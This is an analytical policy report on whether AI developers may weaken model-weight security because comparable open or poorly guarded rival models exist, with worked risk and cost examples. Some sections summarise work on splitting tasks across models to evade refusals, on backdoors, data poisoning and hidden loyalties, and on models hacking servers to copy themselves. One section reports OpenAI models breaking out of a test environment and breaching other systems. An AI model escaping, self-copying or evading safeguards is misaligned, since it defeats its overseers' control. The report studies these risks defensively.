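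OpenAI's case that its model added little in biology depended partly on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main public baseline, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI added them and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished the study a few weeks earlier, its case would have been weaker.

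Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. For a developer trying to show that its model adds little, this error is cautious because it makes the model appear to add more.

OpenAI also let outsiders criticise the method before publication. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. One recommendation led to a new test of lab protocols that the models couldn't have seen in training. This appears to be the test of unpublished protocols, which produced the best evidence against OpenAI's conclusion because gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the open-weight models there.

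### What public models can do now

The public baseline of August 2025 is far out of date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and was not one of the five that OpenAI had used, so the results don't measure the progress exactly. Still, a closed model only as good at hacking as the fine-tuned gpt-oss would almost certainly be worse at it than a public model today.

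Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, raised the baseline again. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and that neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from general release, so here a company could argue that a dangerous closed model has a public equal.

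There is still little evidence for that argument. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro might therefore match Mythos 5 at moving through a network but be worse at building exploits. But an attacker could try to restore this ability through further training, so a fair test would include a version of the model retrained in this way.

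Moonshot AI's comparisons of its model with others mostly concern ordinary work. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on a coding benchmark, against 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Such scores can help someone choose a programming assistant, but they don't show that the three models are equally dangerous.

Two cyber tests by the same institute can give different results. On 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, UK AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older. On the 32-step network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models of its time. A company with a closed model as good as Opus 4.5 could have called DeepSeek V4-Pro as good as its own model or clearly worse, depending on the test. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro's overall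 abilities about eight months behind the frontier.

Recent evidence about biology is more limited. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. A developer that wanted to claim that a public model matches its own in biology would probably have to test the open-weight models itself, as OpenAI did.

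### Checking the other model

Williams and colleagues say that before a company weakens its protections because of another model, it must establish that the other model has the dangerous capability, that the other model has weaker protection, and that the change would not meaningfully raise the total risk. In October 2025, they found that companies' safety frameworks didn't explain how to carry out any of these checks.

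A company can easily overestimate a public model's capability, especially if it relies on the developer's announcements. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test, whose answers the model couldn't have seen in training. A company that trusted Z.ai's claim might have lowered the security of a model that had no public equal.

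CAISI could check because it had downloaded GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. Outsiders can't do that with a rival company's closed model. They can use the paid service, but its safeguards may block the dangerous tasks, and the rival may forbid such tests or notice them. Companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models by agreement. Even with full access, the answer can be unclear. Anthropic, for example, applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them.

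If a developer misjudges how well another company protects its model, it will probably underestimate that protection. Companies keep many of their defences secret, and testing a model's behaviour reveals little about how its developer guards the weights. Williams and colleagues add that a company under competitive pressure may be biased towards overrating its own protections and underrating its rivals'. With an open-weight model, there is almost no protection to misjudge, because the weights are already public.

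A developer cannot easily show that its model won't raise the total risk, whether the model it is compared with is open or closed. Williams and colleagues say that misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Switching to a public model can be difficult even when the download is free. According to Maier, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes much more hardware than most people own. A stolen model with the same test scores but a tenth the size would be far more useful to a small criminal group. Wallace and colleagues also note that their scores might not capture differences in how easy models are to run and fine-tune, or in how often they give false answers.

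### How large a gap is meaningful?

Google doesn't define "meaningfully different". Benchmark points are the easiest measure to obtain, but small differences are unreliable. On the test of practical biological knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3. In the model card, which covers the final release version, o3 scores higher. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Wallace and colleagues for a 1.2-point gap in o3's favour. This difference changes sign with the version of the model, so it can't support a decision about security.

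Scores from separate reports are also hard to compare. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on CAISI's exploit test on 8 July 2026 and 24 per cent on the same test two weeks later, in the joint assessment with UK AISI. The 2.6-point gap is well outside the standard error of 0.9 points, so it probably reflects a difference in how the testers ran the model.

A test that finds no difference between two models doesn't prove that they are equally capable. If a closed model scores two points higher than a public one, with a margin of error of five points either way, the true gap could be seven points. A small enough test will nearly always fail to find a difference, which gives a company that wants lower security a reason to test as little as possible. The company could instead state in advance the largest gap it would accept, then collect enough data to show that the true gap is smaller.

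Success on whole tasks is more informative than partial-credit scores, because attackers care about the outcome. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on the exploit test, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent. These scores give credit for intermediate steps, such as making a program crash, so a model can score points without completing an exploit. For the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, UK AISI and CAISI recorded no successes for Kimi K3 in 41 tasks, against an average of 20 for the best models.

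The average result on the simulated corporate network could mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that Kimi K3 couldn't finish. It reached step 17 of 32 on average but completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The best closed models finished six or seven times.

A small difference in the success rate at each step can produce a large difference over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 93.1 per cent of the time will finish about one attack in ten (0.931³² ≈ 0.1), and one that succeeds 98.9 per cent of the time will finish about seven in ten. A benchmark of single steps would show a gap of less than six percentage points, although the stronger model would complete seven times as many attacks. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this is roughly the difference between Kimi K3 and the best closed model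 on the simulated network.

How much that difference matters depends on the target. An attacker who can try 20 times, with a one-in-ten chance each time, has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues note that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. The public model might therefore be nearly as dangerous as the closed one to a badly monitored company, but much less dangerous than the closed one to a well-monitored company. Ten attempts are also too few to establish the success rate, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

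CAISI's overall scale has a similar problem. It combines many tests into one number, and a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it 91 per cent of the time, and if the weaker model solves it 1 per cent of the time, the stronger one should solve it about 9 per cent. The scale treats a model's advantage in odds as the same for every task, so it would fit poorly if a public model was nearly as good as the developer's at most steps but couldn't do the last one.

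Some thresholds are much less significant than the difference between a working exploit and a failed one. OpenAI's test of unpublished protocols has 52 questions and an indicative threshold of 36.4 per cent, the experts' score. A model exceeds that threshold with 19 correct answers (36.5 per cent) but not with 18 (34.6 per cent), so a single answer could put a public model and a closed model on opposite sides. A developer shouldn't treat that as proof of a meaningful difference, but it also shouldn't dismiss a small gap without checking whether the extra answers concern a step that had been stopping attackers.

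Trials with human participants come closest to measuring uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial at Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People with little relevant training planned simulated attacks. One group had an AI model from the start, one never had it, and one wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In some cases they rated the instructions in plans written with the model as highly as an expert's, but the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

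The group without the model had an ordinary search engine, so the trial measured what the model adds to the internet rather than to open-weight models. To show that a closed model adds little to what is public, a developer could run a similar trial in which one group uses the closed model and another uses the best open-weight model, with neither model refusing requests. The trial would have to be large. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier RAND trial with 15 teams that found no significant difference between those with and without a language model, but a trial of that size could easily miss a real difference.

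Participants should also resemble the likely thieves. Zhang proposes that, before they begin, testers specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two models might help a beginner equally because both can explain the basics, but only one might solve a problem that has held up an expert team. A trial with beginners would then find no meaningful difference, even though a state that stole the better model could do much more harm.

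## Which harms from theft remain when a comparable model is public?

If a developer finds that its closed model is no better than the best open-weight models at any dangerous task, a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack would gain little from stealing the closed model. But capability tests measure only what a model can do for an attacker, and a break-in can cause other harms.

| Harm | How far an equal public model reduces it | What remains |
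|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the stolen model | Almost entirely, if the models have the same strengths | Gains from using both models together |
| Secret changes to the company's own model | Hardly at all | Damage to everyone who relies on that model |
| A model copying itself out | Hardly at all | An unsupervised copy that may behave dangerously |
| Faster AI research by the thief | Mostly, if the public model is equally good at research | Small advantages that build up |
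| Leaked training methods | Partly | Know-how that the public model's developer hasn't published |
| The developer's commercial loss | Partly | Lost sales, liability and lost trust |

### Misuse

Misuse risk stays the same only if three conditions set by Williams and colleagues hold: attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from combining the two. Their doubts about the first two matter most for safeguards, where the attacker may be an ordinary customer. That customer might know only the most famous chatbot, and might never rent a server and install an open-weight model. If the famous chatbot stopped refusing dangerous requests, it would help people who would otherwise give up.

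Neither problem would hinder a thief much. A group that can break into an AI company can also look up which open-weight models are best at hacking. It would need hardware to run a stolen model anyway, so using a public one instead would add little expense. The public model may even be easier to run, because it comes with instructions and tested software.

The first two conditions are less likely to hold if the thief passes the model on. A leak from a famous company would make headlines, and some people who had never heard of the comparable open-weight model might download the stolen one. They would still need suitable hardware, so the extra harm is probably small unless the stolen model runs on much cheaper machines than the public one.

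The third condition is the hardest to meet. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired closed models that refuse malicious requests with weaker open-weight models that mostly comply. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking part of a job to the closed model and the easy but openly malicious part to the open-weight model.

In one experiment, models had to write working software with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and the open-weight Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3 per cent of the time at best. Together they succeeded in 43 per cent of 300 tasks. On 130 hacking tasks, the best pair succeeded 22 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for the better of its two members. Single models that did both parts of each task scored far below the best pairs, so splitting up the work doesn't by itself explain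 the gain. The percentages are rough because one AI model invented the tasks and another graded the answers, but the jump from 3 to 43 per cent is too large for grading errors to explain.

These results are weaker evidence about theft than they appear, because the gain came mostly from getting around the closed model's refusals, which a thief can train away. If anything, the experiments lower the estimate of what theft adds, because an attacker can already get some of a closed model's ability by paying to use it.

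Later work supports this. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 answered almost none of their dangerous biology questions when asked them directly, but an attacker who split the questions up could get about half of them right. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes how training an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless answers can make it more dangerous. The public baseline should therefore include guarded services used alongside open-weight models. But theft would still let an attacker avoid the developer's monitoring, and a model used only internally has no paid service to exploit.

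Two equally capable models without refusals could be more dangerous together than either alone if they had different weaknesses. Suppose an attack has ten steps and each model can do 80 per cent of such steps. An attacker with one model succeeds about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the models' failures are independent, at least one of them can do 96 per cent of the steps. An attacker who has both, and can tell when a step has failed, then succeeds about 66 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁰), or about six times as often.

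That is close to a worst case. Jones and colleagues cite research suggesting that models tend to fail at the same things, and attackers can already combine open-weight models from several companies. The thief gains only from steps that the stolen model can do and no public model can. A developer could measure that gain by having a team of open-weight models attempt the tasks, then repeating the test with its own model added. If the success rate hardly changed, the third condition would hold well enough.

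### Secret changes to a model in service

An intruder who can reach the weights might alter them instead of copying them, and the company would keep serving the altered model to its customers. This would compromise the model's integrity rather than its confidentiality, as theft does. In *AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to spot because the model's test scores fall. A subverted model might behave normally until it encountered a particular phrase, and then write software with hidden flaws.

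A comparable public model does almost nothing to reduce this harm, because the victims are the people who rely on the company's own model. They could switch to the public model once somebody discovered the problem, but that model might have a backdoor too. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train open-weight models to have hidden loyalties that audits based only on the models' behaviour don't detect.

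RAND designed the security levels against theft, so they are only partly relevant to tampering. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger, and an outsider can poison data just by publishing it on the web, which no security around the finished weights can prevent. They cite an Anthropic study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

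A limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop someone from swapping the real weights for an altered version either. To detect a swap, Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checksums. The company computes a short fingerprint of the weights at each stage of development and signs it cryptographically, so any later change will show. In a blog post, Banerjee adds that the company should keep checking the fingerprint while the model is in service. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that attackers can tamper with the weights or the software around them, so the software needs protection too.

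However, many measures protect against both theft and tampering. Limiting access to a few people, requiring a second person's approval and running an insider-threat programme all make it harder to alter weights as well as to copy them. A company that moved from SL3 to SL2 because a comparable model was public could lose these measures along with the ones that only prevent copying. It would do better to relax the limits on outgoing data and keep strict control over who can change the weights.

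A stolen copy can also help someone tamper with the company's models later. Banerjee describes an experiment in which a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference carried over only when both models had the same base model. To influence a company's next model this way, an attacker would need a version of the company's own model, not just an equally capable public one. The attacker would also have to get the company to train on that model's output.

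The same is true, to a lesser degree, of attacks on safeguards. Jones and colleagues note that attackers often develop ways round refusals on open-weight models and then try them on closed ones. Someone with a stolen copy could practise on the closed model itself without the developer noticing.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to tamper with AI systems and insiders moderately likely. They expect less tampering from criminals, who can make more money from theft or ransomware. The risk of tampering is therefore a better argument for SL3 and above, which RAND designed to counter insiders and states, than for the levels below.

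### Models that copy themselves

Google's recommended levels for AI research are also meant to keep a model from copying itself out of the company. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models have the necessary skills. They told each model to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy there. Excluding refusals, the most successful open-weight model copied itself in a third of its attempts. In one demonstration, it spread to three more machines in under three hours.

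The closed models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them an open-weight model's weights to copy. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the attempts in which it didn't refuse. The servers were easy targets, each with a single flaw and no further defences. Because the researchers told the models to copy themselves, the experiment provides no evidence about whether a model would try this unprompted.

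In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from the internet instead of copying them. If an equally capable public model can already spread, there may be little point in stopping a closed model from escaping, because society would have to deal with self-copying AI anyway and defences against one such model would probably help against others.

But models with equal capabilities may behave differently. Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, but the danger of an escaped model depends on what it does without being asked. A closed model could have acquired harmful goals in training that no public model has. Williams and colleagues point out that such risks add up, like those of the two virus laboratories in the earlier example. If a public model and an escaped closed model each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, the public model's existence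 would reduce the added risk from the escape by only a hundredth.

A developer that compares its model with public ones only on the abilities in its thresholds might never test for self-copying, and so miss this risk. According to Air and colleagues, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped self-copying from the thresholds for ASL-3, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases.

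A company that lowered its security because thieves had little to gain would also be lowering it against its own models. In 2025, the UK's AISI found that models could get weights out under simple security set-ups, but struggled to pass identity checks or set up lasting copies. Newer models have since broken into real systems. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face had broken out of a test environment. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Such secrets often include passwords and digital keys, which an outside thief would also want.

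### Faster AI research

A thief with enough computing power could use a stolen model to speed up AI research. If a public model is equally good at research, most of this harm disappears, because the thief could run the public model on the same chips.

Small differences between models matter more here than for most kinds of misuse, because advances in research build on each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that a public model lets a rival laboratory work at twice its normal pace and the stolen model would raise that to 2.2 times the normal pace. Over a year, the stolen model would add 2.4 months of normal progress, which is close to the lead that one top American company typically has over another. If the laboratory used that progress to build a better research model, the gap would keep growing. A 10 per cent difference between models could therefore matter even if it looks negligible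 in a test.

The comparison also has to include the company's internal models, which may be better at research than anything it sells, as one of Anthropic's was in August 2026. A public model as good as the one on sale wouldn't reduce the harm from the theft of a better internal model on the same network.

### What weights reveal about training methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations used to produce them. A public model with the same scores may have been made with quite different methods. If two models are equally capable but one took a tenth as much computing power to train, capability tests wouldn't detect the difference. An attacker could do the same things with either model, but a rival developer could learn far more from the efficient one.

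Any know-how that stolen weights reveal can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If stolen weights revealed enough to advance a rival's methods by eight months, the rival could train an equally good model with half the computing power. It could also sell the methods to others.

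A thief would learn only some of a company's methods from its model weights. For example, it may be hard to work out from the finished model how the company chose its training data. Developers of open-weight models also often publish technical reports, as DeepSeek did for V3. A comparable public model reduces the harm from leaked methods to the extent that its developer has explained how to build it.

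A rival could also train its own model on the stolen model's written reasoning, which companies often hide from customers. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that a flaw in OpenAI's service let researchers move reasoning between models, which could make imitation cheaper. With stolen weights, a rival could generate as much reasoning as its hardware allowed. It could do the same with an equally good open-weight model, so the public model removes most of this benefit of theft.

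Rivals may also be able to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). If the accusation is right, a developer that guards its weights but not its paid service will protect less of its know-how than it expects.

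### The developer's own losses

The spread of better methods usually hurts the company that developed them. Whether it also hurts society is "a complex and highly contested question", according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The spread of a technique could do great good if it improves medical reasoning, or great harm if it makes weapons easier to build.

A company's commercial loss from theft is a poor measure of the harm to society. If a rival used stolen weights to sell the same service at half the price, the company would lose sales but its former customers would save money. The public could still lose in the long run if companies invested less in research because they expected others to steal the results. A calculation of social harm should include only the public's net loss.

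Even so, the commercial loss gives the company a reason to keep security high. In the earlier example, a higher level cost $100 million a year and reduced the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points. When a closely comparable model was public, it prevented only $30 million a year in harm to society. If a theft would also cost the company $1 billion in lost business, the higher level would save the company an average of $150 million a year, so the company would choose it even if no rule required it.

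A comparable public model also weakens this incentive, because customers will pay less for a closed model if they can download one that is just as good. If the company's loss from a theft fell to $500 million, the higher level would save it only $75 million a year and would no longer pay for itself. The company might then lower its security even though tampering and self-copying were as dangerous as before. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough protection against tampering, although a company would suffer if its model turned out to have a backdoor.

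Legal liability could restore some of the incentive. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that recognises a risk, protects against it and later weakens the protection because of a competitor will struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. They compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without exposure in its mine, but some courts would hold all five operators liable. A developer might likewise be liable for harm from a stolen model even if the thief could have used a public one.

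Break-ins can also expose more than weights. In October 2026, hackers twice broke into Fireworks, a company that provides AI tools to more than 10,000 customers, and took billing information and datasets (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). They also gained access to incomplete model weights and some customers' secrets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). In its first notice, Fireworks had reported no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. Even if each of those models had a public equivalent, the customers would still have lost control of their data.

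## Does a rival's weaker security justify weakening one's own?

Stealing a model does less harm when an equally capable one is public, because anyone can already download the public one. Google's parity rule and OpenAI's clause on careless rivals also let a developer justify weaker security by citing a closed model that a competitor guards badly. But a thief has to steal that model before using it, and the attempt may fail. A rival's weak security therefore reduces the value of a developer's own security but rarely eliminates it.

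### Three equal models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers have equally capable closed models, and that each model has a 20 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 48.8 per cent (1 − 0.8³). If one developer cuts its risk of theft to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft falls to 39.2 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to 14.3 per cent.

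The first developer to improve its security lowers the risk that its own model is stolen by 15 percentage points, but lowers the risk that at least one of the three models is stolen by only 9.6, because thieves might steal a rival's model anyway. The 9.6 points are the 15 points multiplied by the 64 per cent chance that both rivals keep their models safe. If one of the rival models were downloadable, that chance and the overall benefit would both be zero.

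In the earlier worked example, a theft did $2 billion of harm and the higher level cost $100 million a year. A fall of 9.6 percentage points is therefore worth $192 million a year, nearly twice what the higher level costs. The lower level would be the better choice only if each rival had more than about a 42 per cent chance of losing its model. At 50 per cent each, for example, the higher level's benefit would be only $75 million a year. So rivals' weaker security can justify weakening one's own, but only if the rivals are very careless.

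This calculation assumes that a second theft adds no harm, which is roughly true if the first thief posts the weights online. A spy agency would probably keep its copy secret, so a criminal gang that later stole another company's model would do new harm. If every theft did the full $2 billion of harm, the higher level would be worth $300 million a year however badly rivals protected their models.

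### When thieves move to an easier target

The result changes if thieves choose the easiest target. Suppose one group makes three attempts a year, each with a 20 per cent chance of success against the weaker security and a 5 per cent chance against the stronger. If one developer improves its security, the group attacks the others instead.

| Developers with stronger security | Chance of at least one theft if attacks are independent | Chance if thieves pick the easiest target |
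|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| One | 39.2% | 48.8% |
| Two | 27.8% | 48.8% |
| All three | 14.3% | 14.3% |

If thieves choose which developer to target, the first two to improve their security protect only themselves. Overall risk falls only when the third improves too. That reduction is worth about $690 million a year and costs the three companies $300 million in total, but none of them can achieve any of it alone.

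Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, distinguish a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker robs only whoever has the least protection, from a "weakest link" game, in which the lowest level of protection determines everyone's safety. The theft of model weights has features of both. A company mainly wants to avoid being the weakest target, because it loses its secrets only if the thief chooses it. For the public, the least secure company is the weakest link, since a model stolen from any company can harm people everywhere.

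Thieves can choose the easiest target only if they can tell which one it is. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991), an economic model of burglary, distinguishes precautions that a burglar can see from outside, such as bars on the windows, from hidden ones, such as a safe. In the model, only the visible ones send the burglar to another house. Most of an AI company's defences are hidden, so a thief may not discover them until an attack is under way. A company that announces a high security level makes its defences more visible, like a car owner who puts an alarm company's sticker in the window.

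Bank robberies provide some evidence. The economists Maheshri and Mastrobuoni studied all Italian bank robberies over a decade, along with when banks hired and fired guards. A guard made a robbery 35 to 40 per cent less likely, but additional robberies at nearby unguarded banks offset more than half of this reduction, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When defense is not a public good* (2020). If model thieves behaved the same way, less than half of the first developer's 9.6 points would remain. The benefit would be under $96 million a year, slightly less than the cost.

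Model thieves probably differ from bank robbers, and from one another:

- A criminal gang that wants any good hacking model has every reason to move to an easier target.
- An employee who wants to leak a model can usually leak only the employer's.
- An intelligence agency can attack several companies at once, and may want all of their models to learn how each company works.

Better protection against insiders therefore keeps most of its value even if rivals have none. Protection against criminals loses the most.

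The three models in the example are also equally dangerous, which real models often aren't. Mikos (2006) argues, contrary to the common view, that precautions can be worthwhile even if they only shift crime to someone else. People who would suffer most from a crime tend to protect themselves best, so shifting it to others can reduce the total harm. Similarly, if a theft from the leading developer would do $2 billion of harm and a theft from its weaker rival $500 million, each theft that moves to the rival prevents $1.5 billion of harm. The developer with the most dangerous model therefore has the least reason to copy a rival's security.

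### The case for acting together

Google writes that its recommended security levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". For models that can automate AI research, it recommends SL4 but again says that the field as a whole must adopt that level.

Google doesn't spell out the argument, but there is a good one for such models. A hostile state might need only one copy to cause a catastrophe, and it can keep trying to steal one. If each attempt against the least secure developer has a 20 per cent chance of success, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. The other developers could do little to change this, however much they spent on security.

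Security could backfire if it slowed careful developers so much that a careless one took the lead, because the most dangerous model would then be the easiest to steal. Williams and colleagues think companies may worry that security will put them at a disadvantage, but also note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff.

A strict rule that binds only one company may also make that company less honest with itself. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a slowdown while rivals kept building. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. Still, a company that knows it will never have to act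 alone has less reason to understate its systems' capabilities.

These are strong reasons to want a common standard, but weaker reasons for a company to lower its security before one exists. Google's word "only" is also too strong. If attacks are independent, the first developer to improve still gets nearly two-thirds of the benefit it would have had with no rivals. If thieves instead pick the easiest target, the least secure developer can't use the argument, because its own security determines the total risk. A safer developer might do more good by sharing tools and warnings with that rival than by cutting its own protection.

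A company can also improve its security without waiting for the others. The passage that StanislavKrym posted from Amodei's November 2026 essay says that Anthropic acted "proactively" when it delayed training for six weeks, and that no security incident prompted the delay. One delay doesn't show that a company could bear the cost of SL4 alone for years.

### What happens when everyone matches

If every company may match its least secure competitor, that competitor sets the standard for all of them. Suppose three companies with similar models are at SL3, SL2+ and SL2. The first two could drop to SL2. If the third later slipped to SL1, the others could drop to SL1 as well, even though none of the models had become less dangerous.

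Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and warn that a single defector could set it off quickly. They also describe a slower version, in which small increases in risk add up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' policies, likewise warns that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards across the industry. It adds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and that it isn't clear who has the final say. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that a company had broken its own rules by matching a rival's weaker security.

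The mere suspicion that someone will defect can be enough to undermine joint protection. Grossklags and colleagues show that in the weakest-link game, this protection becomes more fragile as the number of players grows. If each of three companies has a 5 per cent chance of neglecting its security, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent. With thirteen companies, it is 49 per cent. Players who expect a defection stop paying for protection and prepare to limit their own losses instead, for example by keeping backups. Backups don't help against a stolen model, so AI companies might respond differently, but the public would have to rely on whatever defences it had.

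Secrecy also makes restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, but they find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. The model is about speed, but a company's security is at least as easy to hide as its capabilities.

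No company can easily check a rival's security, and a wrong estimate can reverse the decision. Suppose a developer believes that each of its two rivals has a 50 per cent chance of losing its model, when the true figure is 20 per cent. It would value the higher security level at $75 million a year and reject it, although the true value is $192 million. Outside reviewers could only roughly estimate the security levels of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Williams and colleagues note that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of judging even their own protections.

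### Legal liability

A developer could argue that the thief would otherwise have stolen from another company, but some courts might still hold the developer liable, as in the asbestos case. Williams and colleagues consider this a real risk for AI companies, though they don't offer a full legal analysis.

Such liability would largely remove the incentive to match a careless rival's weak security. If a court made a developer pay for all $2 billion of harm from the theft of its model, cutting the annual chance of theft from 20 to 5 per cent would save the developer an average of $300 million a year. Its rivals' security would not affect this saving if attacks were independent. In practice, a victim might be unable to prove which model an attacker had used, and the developer might not have $2 billion.

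Liability could also lead companies to avoid setting high standards, or to lower them quietly, because a company's earlier, stricter policy can count against it.

### Conditions on matching a rival

OpenAI says its duty to stay more protective than the rival is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. This duty does stop two companies from citing each other's low security to justify their own, since they can't both be more secure than the other.

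However, the duty sets no minimum. If the rival is at SL1, SL2 would satisfy it. When thieves pick the easiest target, even a selfish company would choose to be slightly more secure than the weakest one, because that sends the thieves to the rival. The public is no safer as a result. A fixed minimum, such as SL3 for models above a given threshold, would limit how far a company could lower its security in response to a careless rival.

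Public notice, which OpenAI's clause requires and Google's rule doesn't, lets customers, regulators and researchers challenge a decision. But when the comparison is with a closed model, thieves also learn that the company is weakening its security and that a particular rival is even easier to steal from. The company could reduce this risk by announcing only that it had used the exception and which dangerous ability was involved, and giving the details to a regulator in private.

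The regulator or an independent auditor could also check the rival's security. An auditor with access to both companies could confirm that the rival's protection was weaker without telling either company how the other's defences worked. This would be much better evidence than a guess by a competitor that wants to save money. But a finding that the rival protects a dangerous model badly would also raise the question of why the rival shouldn't be made to improve.

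Williams and colleagues planned further briefs on how the industry could reduce these problems and how governments might respond. GovAI's annual report for 2025 mentions the concerns they identified, but no later brief seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Common minimum standards

A common minimum would improve the weakest company's security directly. Shavell gives the example of a condominium association that decides every owner should install window bars or a safe. Theft then becomes less rewarding everywhere, so thieves attempt it less often. A single household ignores this effect because its own precautions hardly change how attractive burglary is.

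Shavell also finds that victims acting together may spend more than is good for society, because stolen goods merely pass from one person to another. This objection doesn't apply well to dangerous models, because the main victims of a theft may be people whom the thief attacks with the model, and their losses are real losses to society.

The closest thing to a common American standard is the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the controls that Mascellino describes address what models can do and whether they break into other systems, not theft of the models.

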